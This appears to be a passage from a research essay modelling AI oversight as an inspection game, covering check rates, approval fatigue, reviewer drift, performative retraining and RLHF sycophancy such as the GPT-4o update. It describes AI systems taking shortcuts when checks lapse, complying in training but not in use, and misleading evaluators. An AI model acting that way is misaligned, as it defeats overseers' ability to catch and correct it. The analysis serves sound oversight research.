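Both sides would benefit from leading, but the overseer would benefit more. If the AI leads, the overseer does about as well as at the Nash equilibrium.

Checking just over 25% of tasks would be risky against a real model, because its behaviour is unlikely to change completely at an exact threshold. Suppose the AI's shortcut rate instead falls along a steep curve as checks increase, with a precision of λ = 10. If the overseer checked 26% of tasks, the AI would still take shortcuts on 40% of tasks, and the overseer would lose 1.74 per task. An overseer who anticipated this response would do best by checking about 37%, which would reduce shortcuts to below 1% and the loss to about 0.40. An overseer who reacted only to recent results would settle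 at 28% and lose 1.

An overseer can find a good checking rate without knowing the AI's payoffs, but needs to keep each rate in place until the AI has adapted to it. Cutting checks from 30% to 20% of tasks lowers the loss by 0.1 per task at first, but the loss rises to 4.2 once the AI adapts. By then, the overseer will find a shortcut in every check, even if the harm stays hidden.

### When training and release take turns

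In practice, which side adapts faster can change between training and release. During training, a developer may update a model many thousands of times against a fixed set of human judgements. After release, the developer freezes the model's weights, and people adapt to the model until the next version arrives. A frozen model can still react to what it reads, such as a notice that someone will audit its work, but it no longer learns from being caught.

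Suppose each new model learns a best response to how people were checking at the end of the previous release. If they were trusting everything, the new model takes every shortcut. People go on trusting it for a fraction f of the release, at a loss of 5 per task, and then start checking everything, at a loss of 1. The next model learns from those checks and always complies. People keep checking it for a fraction g of the release and then relax, so the following model takes every shortcut again. Over the two releases, the average loss per task is

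(1 + 4f + g)/2.

If people take half of each release to adapt, they lose 1.75 per task, as in the simple cycle of best responses. If they take a tenth, they lose 0.75, which is less than they lose at the Nash equilibrium. Freezing the weights helps overseers who adapt quickly because the model cannot respond when they change their checks. But people lose four times as much from a delay in noticing a bad model as from an equal delay in relaxing checks on a good one, and bad models are harder to notice when nobody is checking.

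An overseer who leads would keep the checking rate above the threshold throughout every release. This is difficult because a frozen model that is complying won't behave worse if the checks stop, and stopping them saves money until the next version. The checks are worthwhile only because they shape the judgements that train the next model.

A developer could try to avoid this problem by checking often in training and letting users check rarely. That works only if the model cannot tell training from use. Otherwise, it might learn to comply in training and take shortcuts when users rely on it.

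### Old feedback and the order of updates

Human judgements may be months old by the time a model trains on them, and in the inspection game such delays make cycling worse. In the gradient steps from earlier, x and y are the distances of trust and shortcuts from equilibrium, and the step size h is 0.01. If the overseer moves first and the AI reacts to its new rate, 4x² + 5y² − 20hxy stays constant, so play follows a closed loop. If both move at once, each reacts to the other's position before the step, and play spirals outward by about 0.1% per step. If each reacts to the other's position one step before that, the spiral grows by about 0.3% per step, and the distance from equilibrium doubles in about 230 steps instead of 700.

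Taking turns therefore stops play from spiralling outward but doesn't bring it to the equilibrium. This benefit depends on each side reacting to the other's latest behaviour, so a developer who trains a new model on judgements of the model before last loses it.

The order of updates can matter far more when there are more than two players, for instance if an outside auditor also changes its tests in response to the developer and the users. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies games with random payoffs in which one player at a time switches to a best response. When players take turns in a fixed order, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the number of players or actions grows. When the next player is chosen at random, play almost always reaches a pure equilibrium if the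 game has one. This second result has been proved only for games with two actions and many players, but the paper's simulations suggest that it holds for any game with at least three players.

Players who move in a fixed order can get stuck in a cycle that a change of order would break. In one example, three players with two actions each repeat the same four outcomes forever if they move in the order 1, 2, 3. If they move in a random order, they eventually leave the cycle and reach the game's only pure equilibrium. But the runs that reached equilibrium took longer on average when the order was more random.

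With two players, the order of moves doesn't affect the chance of reaching equilibrium. If the same player moves twice in a row, the second move changes nothing, so play goes through the same outcomes in the same sequence. The inspection game has no pure equilibrium, so random timing can't lead best responses to one. An overseer and one AI system therefore couldn't stop cycling by making release dates unpredictable. With a developer, several users and an auditor, irregular timing might help play reach equilibrium.

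### Where the schedule departs from the theory

The two-timescale theorems assume that the same side always adapts faster and that its relative speed keeps growing. When developers alternate between training and release, the model adapts faster for a few weeks, then doesn't learn at all for months. Step sizes don't shrink towards zero either, because a new version can differ from the last as much as the last differed from the one before it.

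The theorems also require the fast side to have a single response that changes smoothly. Smoothing removes the jump in the AI's response at 25% checks, but training may still end in different places depending on where it starts. The same human judgements could therefore produce one model that takes shortcuts and another that doesn't.

The theorems require feedback about the current strategies in an unchanging game, but old judgements describe an earlier model, and a more capable model may find shortcuts that earlier ones could not. Most of the theorems also assume that errors in the feedback average out to zero. Vidyasagar allows some bias, but reviewers who consistently miss the same kind of shortcut would give every new model the same wrong signal, and more training would only fit the model more closely to that signal.

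## How do human overseers change as they work with AI systems?

In the inspection game, a check always finds any shortcut the AI took, so the overseer can adapt only by checking more or less often. If the AI takes shortcuts on 2% of tasks, an overseer who trusts it loses an average of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 per task, while one who checks loses 1. A best-responding overseer stops checking altogether.

Such an overseer would also stop checking quickly. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every shortcut rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After four clean checks in a row, the engineer's estimate of the rate is one in six, or about 17%, which is already below the 20% at which checking becomes worthwhile. Real overseers seldom behave like this, and many keep checking in some form but notice less.

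### Approvals and interruptions in the field

Some of the best field data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In late 2025, by default it asked users to approve each action, but they could instead turn on full auto-approval and interrupt the agent when they wanted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked auto-approval and interruptions among people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns for people with about 10 sessions to around 9% for more experienced users.

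Fewer approvals could mean that people are neglecting oversight, or that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation because interruptions also rose. But someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, so most interruptions probably come from auto-approved sessions. Auto-approval doubled and interruptions almost doubled, so people may have watched each auto-approved session no more closely than before.

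Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many faults overseers catch. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and Claude attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive.

The rise in auto-approval is in the direction of a best response if the agent rarely makes serious mistakes. The data can't show whether the rise is the right size, because they don't include how often faults occur or how much harm they cause. Auto-approval appears to rise far more slowly than it would if each user switched after four clean checks, but the average could also rise smoothly if many people each switched suddenly at different times. Reaching 750 sessions in the five months before publication took an average of about five a day, and the people who used the agent that much may have been more trusting from the start.

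People also choose which parts of an agent's work to check closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers begin overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning the work. One plan shapes many later actions, so reading plans closely and skimming permission requests could be a sensible use of time. The inspection game can't represent this choice because it has only one kind of check.

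### Checks that find little

An approval rate of 97% could mean that reviewers are careless or that 97% of requests are safe. To find out which, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

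Anthropic published the result in support of its decision to replace most human approvals with an automated check. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command, and approving requests without checking them may have been their best response. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. The decline over a session therefore comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

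Still, the result shows how much the inspection game leaves out. Let d be the probability that a check finds a shortcut when there is one, and suppose that a shortcut that a check misses has the same payoffs as an unchecked one. If the AI takes shortcuts at rate q, a check saves 5qd on average, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 1/(5d). If the overseer checks at rate c, a shortcut is worth 1 − 4cd to the AI, which is zero when c = 1/(4d).

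| Chance that a check finds a shortcut | Checks | Shortcuts | Undetected shortcuts | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 20% | 15% | −1 |
| 70% | 36% | 29% | 21% | −1.43 |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% | −2 |
| 13.6% | 0% | 100% | 100% | −5 |

In the last row, a check saves the overseer only 5 × 0.136 = 0.68 even if a shortcut is certain, which is less than the 1 the overseer gives up to check. The overseer therefore never checks, and the AI always takes the shortcut. They don't cycle because each now has a dominant action. At any detection rate below 25%, even checking every task would not deter the AI.

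### When faults are rare

Psychologists studied overseers of automated systems long before coding agents existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't fix it.

Some of this may be a best response, since attention to the machine takes time from other work. Neville Moray argued in the early 2000s that a missed fault is evidence of complacency only if the person was monitoring less than an ideal observer would. The finding about practice is harder to explain this way, because people would learn the right amount of monitoring through practice.

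Even people who look for faults are more likely to miss one when faults are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

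The effect also occurs among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false alarm rate was 27% in that session and 20% in normal screening, but the difference was not statistically significant.

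*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger effects, so the average may be an overestimate.

A best-responding observer would require more evidence when cancer is rare, because a faint shadow is then more likely to be harmless. If the stakes stay the same, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% should multiply the required strength of evidence by 99. A standard calculation from the radiologists' error rates suggests that they only about doubled it, which is a change in the right direction but much too small. Misses matter more in a clinic than in an experiment, which could account for some of the gap. To account for all of it,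 a miss would have to matter about 50 times as much, relative to a false alarm, in the clinic as in the experiment.

The radiologists may therefore have missed fewer cancers than they would have by best responding to the odds. Evans and colleagues accept that caution about reporting rare events is usually adaptive, but doubt that it suits cancer screening. An overseer looking for rare and very harmful actions by an AI is in a similar position.

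Other findings fit a best response less well. An overseer who best responds should put in the same effort if a fault becomes half as common and twice as harmful. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that when rewards and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect on how people searched. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention, which people don't deliberately choose.

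Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward reporting no target when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes shift the other way and count more borderline cases as targets when clear ones become rare. A code reviewer who never learns whether their judgments were right might start to flag harmless changes.

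### After the AI makes a visible mistake

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, the code failed the automatic tests that came with the task, and a comment explained the problem. In the rest, the code passed those tests but contained a silent defect. The instructions had warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

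People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

A best response also calls for more care after a failure, but this effect faded too fast to match one. An engineer who began with no idea of the fault rate and then saw one fault would need to see eight clean tasks before estimating the rate at below 20%. People can also overreact to mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm err became less willing to rely on it, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster.

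In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, people went beyond the required tests, for instance by trying an example or asking the agent to check its own work. Counting these efforts would not have revealed the problem, because only 35 of them focused on a relevant risk and produced evidence of the defect, and people misread that evidence in five cases. People usually did not realize that they had missed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where it remained.

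Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions had done. These results showed them what they had missed, which most feedback in a search for rare targets doesn't do. That may have helped them improve, but they had also had more practice by then.

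### When the overseer's own judgement changes

Working with an AI can also change what a person counts as a fault. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half of the groups were more sad. On their own, 50 people called 49.9% of the groups sad. They then did 300 more trials with an AI that called about 65% of the groups sad. In each trial, they gave an answer before seeing the AI's. The share of these first answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials with the AI to 61% in the last.

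In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. An algorithm whose estimates averaged 25 percentage points too high raised people's own estimates by about 2 points over 30 trials. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot measured no difference in influence.

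Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from an AI that seems to be a better judge. But when the AI is biased, learning from it makes people's judgments worse, and they underestimate how much it has influenced them. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. A reviewer who sees an AI system alter tests every day might likewise come to regard altered tests as normal. If developers then train the next model on that reviewer's ratings, the model could learn the same lower standard.

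Overseers' skills can change too. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. In a 2025 study of four endoscopy centres in Poland, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the decline. If reviewers do lose skill, d falls even if they check as often as before.

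### What an oversight game has to include

The most important addition is a detection rate that depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose again that the AI takes shortcuts on 2% of tasks, but the overseer keeps checking 25% of tasks out of habit and finds only 70% of the shortcuts in those. The overseer loses about 0.33 per task, compared with 0.1 for one who stops checking. A shortcut is worth 1 − 4 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.3 to the AI, compared with 1 if nobody checks. Shortcuts would therefore return in both cases, though probably more slowly if the overseer keeps checking. That overseer would still be recording checks on 25% of tasks as shortcuts returned.

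Because reviewers detect a smaller share of shortcuts as they become rarer, the shortcut rate can also settle at a new level. In Wolfe's experiment, people found 93% of targets at a prevalence of 50% and 70% at 1%. Suppose detection changes linearly with the log-odds of a shortcut between those points, and company policy fixes checks at 30% of tasks. The AI then does equally well with or without shortcuts when reviewers detect 83% of those in the tasks they check, which happens when it takes shortcuts on about 13% of tasks. Below that rate, reviewers miss enough shortcuts for the AI to benefit from taking more, and above it they catch enough for the AI to benefit from taking fewer. With perfect detection, the same policy would eliminate shortcuts. To reduce shortcuts to 1% of tasks, the company would have to check about 36% of tasks.

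To predict how overseers' behavior changes, as well as where it settles, the game also needs a realistic model of their memory. A single learning rate isn't enough, because people seem to relax after one good result but take many sessions to change their settings. They also learn from events outside the game. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner reported becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. The effort of checking may change too, since most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell.

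The choice between reading plans and approving actions matters only if the AI can depart from an approved plan, and drifting standards matter most when the same reviewers work with one system for a long time. The detection rate always matters, because it determines whether a given amount of checking deters anything. An organisation can measure it by planting known faults in the normal flow of work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. The planted faults have to be rare, or reviewers will catch a larger share of them than of real faults.

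## What happens when a retrained system changes the feedback it learns from?

If reviewers' standards drift as they work with an AI system, the ratings that developers use to train the next model drift too. Each version then helps produce the data its successor learns from. Similarly, if a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default on a loan, the bank charges more interest, which makes a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and work out the conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

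In this framework, a set of numbers θ describes a model, and the distribution of the data depends on which θ is in use. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that this distribution can shift when θ changes by one unit. A loss function measures how badly a model fits the data. Retraining picks the θ with the lowest loss on the data that resulted from using the previous model.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that would result from deploying that model. A trainer who takes the current data as given can reach a stable model, but finding an optimal one requires predicting how the data would change.

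### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

ε < γ/β.

Here γ measures strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere as θ varies. Smoothness, β, is the most that the slope of the loss can change when θ or the data shift by one unit.

If two models' parameters differ by 1, the data they bring about differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their loss curves differ by at most εβ. The curves bend upwards at a rate of at least γ, so their lowest points are at most εβ/γ apart. Retraining moves each model to the lowest point of its curve. If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round therefore brings any two models closer together, and retraining leads to the same final model from every starting point.

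The theorem assumes that people fully respond to each model before the trainer fits the next one (complete timescale separation). It also assumes strongly convex losses, which large neural networks do not have, so it indicates what can happen with language models but does not guarantee it.

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the data change abruptly when the model crosses a threshold. A monitor that predicts shortcuts could have this problem. Suppose the engineer checks everything when the monitor puts the chance of a shortcut above 50%, and the AI then complies. Below 50%, the engineer trusts the AI, and it takes the shortcut. If a developer keeps retraining the monitor on the latest data, the inspection game's loop of best responses returns. The monitor's predictions alternate between 100% and 0%, and every one is wrong.

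### A worked case

Suppose θ measures how much an AI system praises its users' work, and z measures how strongly the people who rate its answers reward praise. The trainer minimises

θ²/2 − zθ,

where zθ is the approval that the praise earns and θ²/2 is a penalty for straying from the original model. The average z is 1 + εθ. Raters who have never met the system reward praise at a strength of 1, and exposure to it changes their taste.

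For any fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Both γ and β equal 1 here, so retraining settles if ε lies between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.25, raters come to like praise more as they get used to it. Starting from zero, θ takes the values 1, 1.25 and 1.31, approaching 1/(1 − ε), or 1.33. At ε = −1.2, raters quickly tire of praise, and θ goes from zero to 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and 1.59, where a negative value means unprompted criticism. Each round leaves θ 20% farther from the stable point of 0.45.

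A trainer who anticipates the raters' response instead minimises θ²/2 − (1 + εθ)θ by choosing θ = 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2 when ε = 0.25. Scores in the next table are losses with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

| Trainer | Praise (θ) | Raters' taste for praise (z) | Score by raters' new taste | Score by raters' original taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains once | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
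| Retrains until stable | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Anticipates the effect | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 |

The anticipating trainer gets the best score on the measure it uses, but does so by changing the raters. By their original taste, its model is no better than one that never praises anyone. Even the changed raters would prefer less praise, since at z = 1.5 a model with θ = 1.5 would score 1.125. The trainer gives more praise than they want because the extra praise makes them value all of the model's praise more.

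Perdomo and colleagues note that when people react strategically to a classifier, the performative optimum is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the classifier's owner as leader. In the inspection game the overseer gains by leading, but when a system is retrained on feedback, the developer leads and the people meant to judge the system follow. A developer who anticipates their reactions therefore makes their judgement a weaker check.

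If ε is 0.5 or more, the anticipating trainer has no best choice, because more praise always improves the score. Ordinary retraining still settles, for example at θ = 4 when ε = 0.75. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with the same threshold, γ/(2β). It also constructs problems in which the only stable model is the worst possible one on the trainer's own measure. A model that no longer changes with retraining is therefore only weakly shown to be good.

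### Slow raters, old data and fresh raters

With ε = −1.2, retraining diverges because the model and the raters each respond fully to the other's latest change. Weakening either response can stop the divergence. In 2022, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj published a version of the theory in which people move only part of the way towards their new response between releases. If they move halfway in the worked case, the distance from the stable point shrinks by 90% each round instead of growing by 20%.

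A developer can get a similar effect by training on all past ratings instead of only the latest. The successive values of θ are then 1, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.45, and the last of these is the stable point to two decimal places. More generally, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that if a developer updates a model by any no-regret rule, a uniform mixture of all the versions so far becomes performatively stable, however people respond. This means that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture brought about.

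This convergence holds only for the average over time, so the latest version, which is normally the one a developer releases, may be far from stable. Using the mixture would mean choosing an old or new version at random for each task. Farina and Perdomo accept randomisation because a single stable model may not exist, and when εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding one that does exist is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The method may also need many releases, since the error typically shrinks no faster than about 1/T after T releases. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, describes a method that needs exponentially fewer.

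Including ratings from people who have never used the system also helps. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) shows that when a share α of the data does not react to the model, retraining settles if ε is below γ/((1 − α)β). In the worked case with ε = −1.2, just over a sixth of the ratings must come from these new raters. With ε = 0.25, getting half of the ratings from them would lower the stable level of praise from 1.33 to 1.14, closer to what raters originally wanted.

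### Several developers, and chaos

When several developers train on feedback from the same public, each one's model changes the others' data. Narang and colleagues proved in 2023, as Farina and Perdomo describe, that retraining converges if the squares of all the developers' ratios εβ/γ add up to less than 1. If each ratio is 0.5, three developers meet this condition but four do not, even though each would easily meet it alone.

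Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show what can happen beyond such limits when several learners predict the same outcome, as hedge funds predict a price, and the outcome moves against their predictions. Each learner adjusts its model by multiplicative weights. If the learning rates are small enough, all the models converge to a stable point that is also optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, the models' paths become chaotic once the learners' total influence on the outcome is large enough. Two paths can then repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again, so small errors in measuring the starting point can ruin any long-term forecast.

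In Piliouras and Yu's simulation, one learner divides its weight between two features, with a stable point at 70% on the first. A short calculation shows that, at a learning rate of 0.05, this point remains stable as long as the total influence is below about 8.5. At an influence of 9, the learner eventually alternates between about 57% and 83% on the first feature. At 14, their simulation is chaotic, even when the learner sees only noisy data. A new developer entering the market adds to the total influence, so it can push the others into cycles even if they change nothing. The result covers only predictions that provoke the opposite outcome, such as praise that makes raters tire of praise.

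### When actions have lasting effects

An AI agent's behaviour can change both its ratings and the situations it meets later. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced performative reinforcement learning in 2023 to study settings where the deployed policy affects both the rewards and the transitions between situations. Their algorithm reaches a stable policy if the environment isn't too sensitive to the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to Markov potential games, which include the Oversight Game. With performative effects, the shared potential changes whenever the players deploy new policies, so the usual proof of convergence, which relies on a fixed potential, has to be modified.

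*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that earlier methods find only stable policies, which are generally suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that finds the optimal one. This aim makes sense for a bank or a traffic service with a trustworthy measure of success. But if a system is trained on approval, a more powerful optimiser would be better at finding policies that change what people approve of.

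### Retraining on human feedback

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the language model may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, developers often repeat the process with new comparisons of the latest model's answers.

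In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of iterated RLHF on a small language model, with a much larger fixed reward model in place of human raters. After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the larger model's score below zero. By the fourth, the same amount of optimisation left the score positive, though most methods gained little after the third round and some exploitation remained. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice, because language models that had learned to exploit the reward model they were trained against often didn't recover.

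Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the same process as a Stackelberg game with the language model as leader and the reward model as follower. The leader's full gradient includes a steering term, which accounts for how the language model's current answers will change the reward model. Standard training omits this term. As a result, they argue, the language model keeps exploiting the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors. Their method adds an approximation of the steering term, which lowers the reward for answers that the reward model currently overrates and raises it for answers that it underrates.

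The test ran for 500 rounds with a language model of about a billion parameters and a second, frozen model as the rater. On 817 questions that tempt models into false answers, another AI judge preferred the corrected model 440 times and the standard one 256 times, with 121 ties. That corrected model was trained with a version of the method that consulted the rater when choosing which answers to learn from. A version that skipped this step won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

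Foresight improves the model in this experiment but harms the raters in the worked case because the raters' preferences change only in the worked case. Gauthier and colleagues hold the true preferences fixed, so new comparisons tend to correct the reward model, and a model that anticipates the correction has less incentive to exploit errors. If the raters themselves change, nothing corrects the shift. Even with fixed raters, the benefit partly depends on the approximation, which counts only how training on an answer changes the reward for that same answer. The exact steering term also counts effects on other answers, so it could favour answers that lead the reward model to overrate others.

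### Models of raters who change

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a feedback loop in which the rater's preferences also change. In each round, a model produces a set of candidates, a simulated user picks favourites, the next model trains on the picks, and the user's preferences shift towards what that model typically produces. If the model trains only on picks, any item with a large enough head start in both the model's output and the user's preferences takes over completely. If enough of the training data comes from a fixed outside source, there is only one equilibrium, and the process reaches it from any starting point.

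When an image generator's user at first liked only aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in its output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user began by liking cats, the output shifted to cats instead. When 90% of the training data were ordinary photographs, each of the ten kinds of image stayed near 10% of the output, whichever of the two the user liked at first.

These simulations are weaker evidence about the effect of changing preferences than they seem. The users began with an extreme taste, and their preferences moved by only 1% of the remaining distance per round, or less than a fifth of the way in 20 rounds. Repeated selection by a user with a fixed taste would have had much the same effect, and Wei and colleagues found lock-in at other rates of drift too. The theorem doesn't explain the stable runs either. At the strength of preference Wei and colleagues used, it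 guarantees a single equilibrium only if users' picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data, and in the experiment they made up a tenth.

In the inspection game, a change in the raters alone could affect whether the AI learns to comply. Suppose company policy fixes checks at 30% of tasks. With a penalty of 3, a shortcut is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 to the AI, which learns to comply. Now suppose reviewers punish shortcuts less as shortcuts become more common, so that the penalty falls steadily from 3 if the AI never takes them to 1 if it always does. If the AI takes shortcuts at rate s, each is worth −0.2 + 0.6s. The AI then learns to comply if its initial rate is below one third, and to take every shortcut if its initial rate is higher. Outside raters would help here as well. If more than two thirds of the penalties came from people who still applied the original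 standard, a shortcut's value to the AI would always be negative.

### Evidence from people

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. They then trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the models learned to give the right answer but not to explain it well, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

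A developer who chose between models by human approval could therefore pick the more misleading one. In the inspection game, a more convincing model would lower the detection rate and so lead to more undetected shortcuts at equilibrium. This can happen without any change in the evaluators, because the model learned to exploit weaknesses they already had.

The best-known case in a widely used product is the update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

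The standard evaluations before release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases, even when user tests look good.

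In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The worked case shows how misleading short tests can be. With ε = −1.2, a model with θ = 1 scores 0.5 with raters who have just met it, which is the best possible score with them, but −0.7 once they have tired of its praise.

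But the episode is evidence that the feedback signal was flawed, not that a model had changed the raters. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers even if no earlier model taught people to like them, and OpenAI didn't report measuring whether one had. The sycophantic version was also in full use for only about three days, so it had little time to affect the ratings that trained later models.

Other experiments show that people's opinions and stated preferences can be influenced. Wei and colleagues cite work in which biased AI writing assistants shifted their users' opinions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces designed to change the preferences people state without changing what they value, so that the reward model can interpret their answers more accurately. If an interface can change the feedback people give, the style of an AI system's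 answers might change it too.

Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces gives a rough estimate of the effect. The AI's bias of about 15 percentage points moved people's own first answers by about 10, a sensitivity of about two thirds. If a new AI copied those people exactly and others then learned from it, the bias would fade over successive rounds, but it would grow if training exaggerated people's bias by more than half.

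| Work | Rounds of retraining | Source of the ratings | Did the raters change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | One | A fixed reward, with people judging the results | Not measured |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | One update | Partly ChatGPT users | Not measured |
| Wolf and colleagues | Four | A fixed model | No |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 500 | A frozen model | No |
| Wei and colleagues | 20 | Simulated users | Yes, by assumption |
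| Glickman and Sharot's faces | None after people changed | People | Yes |

None of this work follows the whole loop, in which a model changes people and their changed ratings then train its successor. Each half is well supported, so the whole loop probably occurs to some extent, but nobody yet knows whether ε for approval of a chatbot is closer to 0.02 or to 0.5. A developer could estimate it by giving a randomly chosen group of people access to a new model for several months, then asking that group and a group without access to rate the same answers. In the worked case, if the first group had used a model with θ = 1.33 and rewarded praise at 1.33 while the second rewarded it at 1, ε would be 0.25. Random choice matters because people who like praise may be more likely to keep using a system that provides it.

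## Do AI systems trained against AI judges reach the predicted equilibria?

Experiments with people rarely last long enough to follow many rounds of retraining. If a second model replaces the human overseer, a developer can train both models for thousands of steps and see whether they approach the predicted equilibrium.

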